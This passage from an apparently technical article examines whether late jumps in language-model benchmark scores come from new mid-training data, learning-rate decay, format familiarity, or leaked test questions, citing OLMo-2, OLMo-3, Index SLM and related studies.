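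The new mixture raised accuracy on GSM8K from 14.7% to 23.0%, on MMLU from 35.7% to 42.6%, and on HumanEval, a programming test, from 17.2% to 23.4%. The score on a group of language-understanding tests fell from 61.5% to 60.1%.

Blakeney and colleagues also varied when the switch happened:

| Share of training on the new mixture | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 35.7% |
| Last 5% | 17.0% | 40.2% |
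| Last 10% | 20.5% | 43.2% |
| Last 20% | 23.0% | 42.6% |
| Last 30% | 24.6% | 41.8% |

Mathematics scores kept improving with more of the new text, but MMLU scores made most of their gain in the first 50 billion tokens. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences between the last three MMLU scores may be noise.

### When the two changes interact

The effect of new data depends on the learning rate. Luo, Sun and colleagues trained 1.5B-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either in random order or sorted so that the best text came last (*How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, 2025). Sorting helped substantially at a constant learning rate, but much of the advantage disappeared when the rate fell. This is a negative interaction like the one in the invented example, though Luo and colleagues reordered one collection instead of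 introducing a new one.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) comes closer to mid-training. In its main experiments, a 630M model that had trained on 200 billion tokens of web text trained on another 21 billion, of which 10%, 25% or 48% were mathematical web pages. With a constant learning rate, saving all the mathematics for the end gave the lowest loss on mathematical text. When the rate fell throughout, introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text worked better. The best results came from keeping the rate high when the mathematics began and lowering it only near the end.

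Unlike Ai2's, these experiments include new data at both constant and falling rates, but they measure loss, not whether the model can solve problems. The main comparisons also lack a copy of the model that continued training on web text alone.

*Index SLM Technical Report* varies both the data and the learning-rate schedule across four runs, but both schedules lower the rate. In two of the runs, the share of carefully selected text rises in the last 10% of training. Under WSD, where the rate only starts to fall at that point, this change gave the best score of the four runs. Under a cosine schedule, where the rate was already low, it slightly reduced the score. The report suggests that a model may need time at a higher rate to adjust to new text.

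No published experiment appears to fill all four cells for a test of mathematical skill in a large model. The developers of *ZGCM-1* (2026), a 7B model from Zhongguancun Academy in China, have released intermediate checkpoints that could help. Its pretraining has a stage of 1 trillion tokens and another of 3.2 trillion with more code and mathematics, and the stated learning rate is constant. Researchers could therefore look for a jump where the data changes but the learning rate doesn't.

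Even that boundary doesn't isolate the effect of the new mixture, because the order of the text changed too. The first stage presented ordinary text in order of increasing vocabulary difficulty, and the second didn't. ZGCM-1's mid-training, on another 600 billion tokens, changes even more, because it also lengthens the training passages from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens.

Scores taken right after a late training stage can also miss a difference between models. In EvoLM, Qi and colleagues' models differed clearly only after further training.

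### New knowledge or practice with the format?

Even when new data clearly causes a jump, the model may not have learned much that is new. Fifty billion tokens contain many facts, but OLMo-2 7B improved by only 3.4 points on TriviaQA. A researcher could test for new knowledge by comparing the model's results on questions about facts that appear only in the new text with its results on equally difficult questions about facts that appear in neither mixture. If the model improves only on the first group, it probably learned those facts from the new text.

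Leaving out a dataset is a less direct test. Blakeney and colleagues repeated the last 10% of training without the mathematical sources. GSM8K accuracy fell to 11.4%, below the 14.7% of the model that never switched. They conclude that these sources supply most of the mathematical ability in both models. But reading comprehension scores also fell, from 43.4% with the mathematical sources to 26.5% without them, which a lack of mathematical knowledge can hardly explain. The missing text may also have taught the model how to answer questions, or the low scores in this run may be due to chance.

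After pretraining, OLMo-2 1B correctly answered half of the questions on TriviaQA but only 26.9% on MMLU, barely better than guessing among four options. Mid-training raised its MMLU score by 17 points and its TriviaQA score by less than five. The model probably knew more than its first MMLU score suggested but couldn't yet answer in MMLU's format, which requires choosing among labelled options.

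A continuous score can test this. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, in *Cracks in the Foundation*, avoid accuracy when they evaluate early checkpoints, because such models answer multiple-choice questions inconsistently. They measure

bits per byte = −log₂ P(right answer) / length of the answer in bytes.

For example, if a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 1/16, the answer takes 4 bits to encode. The word is 8 bytes long, so the score is 0.5 bits per byte, and lower is better. If bits per byte falls smoothly through mid-training while multiple-choice accuracy jumps, the model has probably learned the multiple-choice format rather than the facts.

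Small changes in the data can greatly affect format. *Index SLM Technical Report* describes two anneals from the same checkpoint, one of which included 7% instruction data. That data raised MMLU from 43.8% to 51.2% and GSM8K from 12.8% to 28.9%, but lowered HellaSwag from 63.2% to 57.8%. HellaSwag tests text continuation, so practice at following instructions would be less useful there.

OLMo-3 is a more extreme case. Ai2 tested an experimental mixture without code or mathematics, and the resulting model scored 0.1% at filling in the missing middle of a program. The model trained with the final mixture, which includes programs rearranged for this task, scored 31.7%. The first model still scored 11.9% at writing code in the usual order, compared with 31.2% for the second, so its near-zero score mostly reflects an unfamiliar format.

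The format of training data can also keep a benchmark from detecting a skill. In another OLMo-3 experiment, Ai2 annealed models on instruction data with and without the special markers that separate turns in a chat. Including the markers lowered GSM8K accuracy from 49.4% to zero, because the model began printing them in its answers and the scoring program could not read those answers.

### Leaked questions and skills already present

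New data may also contain the test questions. Ai2 measured the effect by searching OLMo-3's mid-training text for passages from its benchmarks, removing them, and comparing an anneal on the cleaned text with one on the original. Removing the passages substantially lowered scores on several tests, including DROP and Minerva, a set of math problems. On GSM8K, where the whole test had leaked, the model did better with the cleaned text. Ai2 cites another team's explanation that the leaked problems were in a different format from the test.

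Even this comparison can't isolate the effect of memorized answers. Ai2 removed matches with training questions as well as test questions, including over 60,000 training examples for DROP, so the lower scores may partly reflect less practice with that kind of question. Much of the leaked text came from Flan, a collection of instructions that OLMo-2 also trained on. Ai2 had already filtered Flan for OLMo-2, but if that filter missed the same examples, they could explain part of OLMo-2 7B's 20-point gain on DROP. Testing both checkpoints on newly written questions would help rule out memorized answers.

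Finally, mid-training may make it easier for a model to use a skill it already had. When Walsh and colleagues added Flan instruction data to an OLMo-2 mixture and removed the specialized mathematical sources, GSM8K accuracy rose from 28.5% to 46.0%. The model may already have known the arithmetic and learned from the instructions to show its working. But Flan covers many kinds of task, so it may also have taught the model some reasoning.

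To test this, a researcher can train both the earlier and later checkpoints on the same small set of solved problems. If the earlier checkpoint almost catches up, it probably had much of the skill already. The set must be small and must not cover the test's content, or training on it will teach the skill itself. The researcher also needs a copy of the earlier checkpoint annealed on old data, because *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that lowering the learning rate can make a model respond less well to further training.

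A gain that transfers to a different test is better evidence of a general skill. In a microanneal for OLMo-3, 5 billion tokens of OLMo-2's mathematical text raised GSM8K by 38.2 points but MATH, a set of harder competition problems, by only 10.4. Another dataset, which consists of rewritten mathematical web pages, raised GSM8K by 27.4 and MATH by 18.5. OLMo-2's large jump on GSM8K therefore partly reflects text written to resemble that test. (These gains are relative to the checkpoint before annealing, so they include any effect of the lower rate.)

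### What to check in a report of a late breakthrough

To judge whether new data caused a late jump, a reader needs to know when the data and the learning rate changed, and whether the researchers also annealed a copy of the model on the old data. Without that copy, the reader can't attribute a rise at the start of mid-training to the new text. OLMo-2 7B's mid-training takes about 12,000 steps, so scores from only before and after it can't show whether a skill appeared suddenly within the stage. If the final model is an average of several runs, it isn't a point on any one training curve.

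The size of a jump can also mislead because it depends on the starting point. Walsh and colleagues trained models at four peak learning rates and then annealed them. Loss fell more during annealing in the models trained at higher rates, but all the models finished with almost the same loss. By contrast, Bertsch and colleagues gave 26 similar 7B models the same final training on long documents. The models' earlier scores on ordinary tests were close together, but their final scores on a test of long texts ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Small differences in architecture explained much of the gap.

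Many checkpoint studies cover only the first stage of training. Pythia has no second stage, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* takes its checkpoints from the first trillion tokens, while OLMo-2 7B's mid-training begins after almost four trillion. When such a study reports that a model never learned a skill, the finished model may still have it. For example, OLMo-2 1B scored 3.3% on the word problems in GSM8K at the end of its first stage and 43.8% after mid-training.

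Some jumps occur without a change in the data mixture or the learning rate. During the training of Index's 1.9B model, MMLU accuracy stayed near 26% for the first trillion tokens, then rose to about 33% over the next 200 billion. Its developers can't explain the rise. Since 26% is close to guessing, the model may simply have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Measuring bits per byte at the same checkpoints could help test this.
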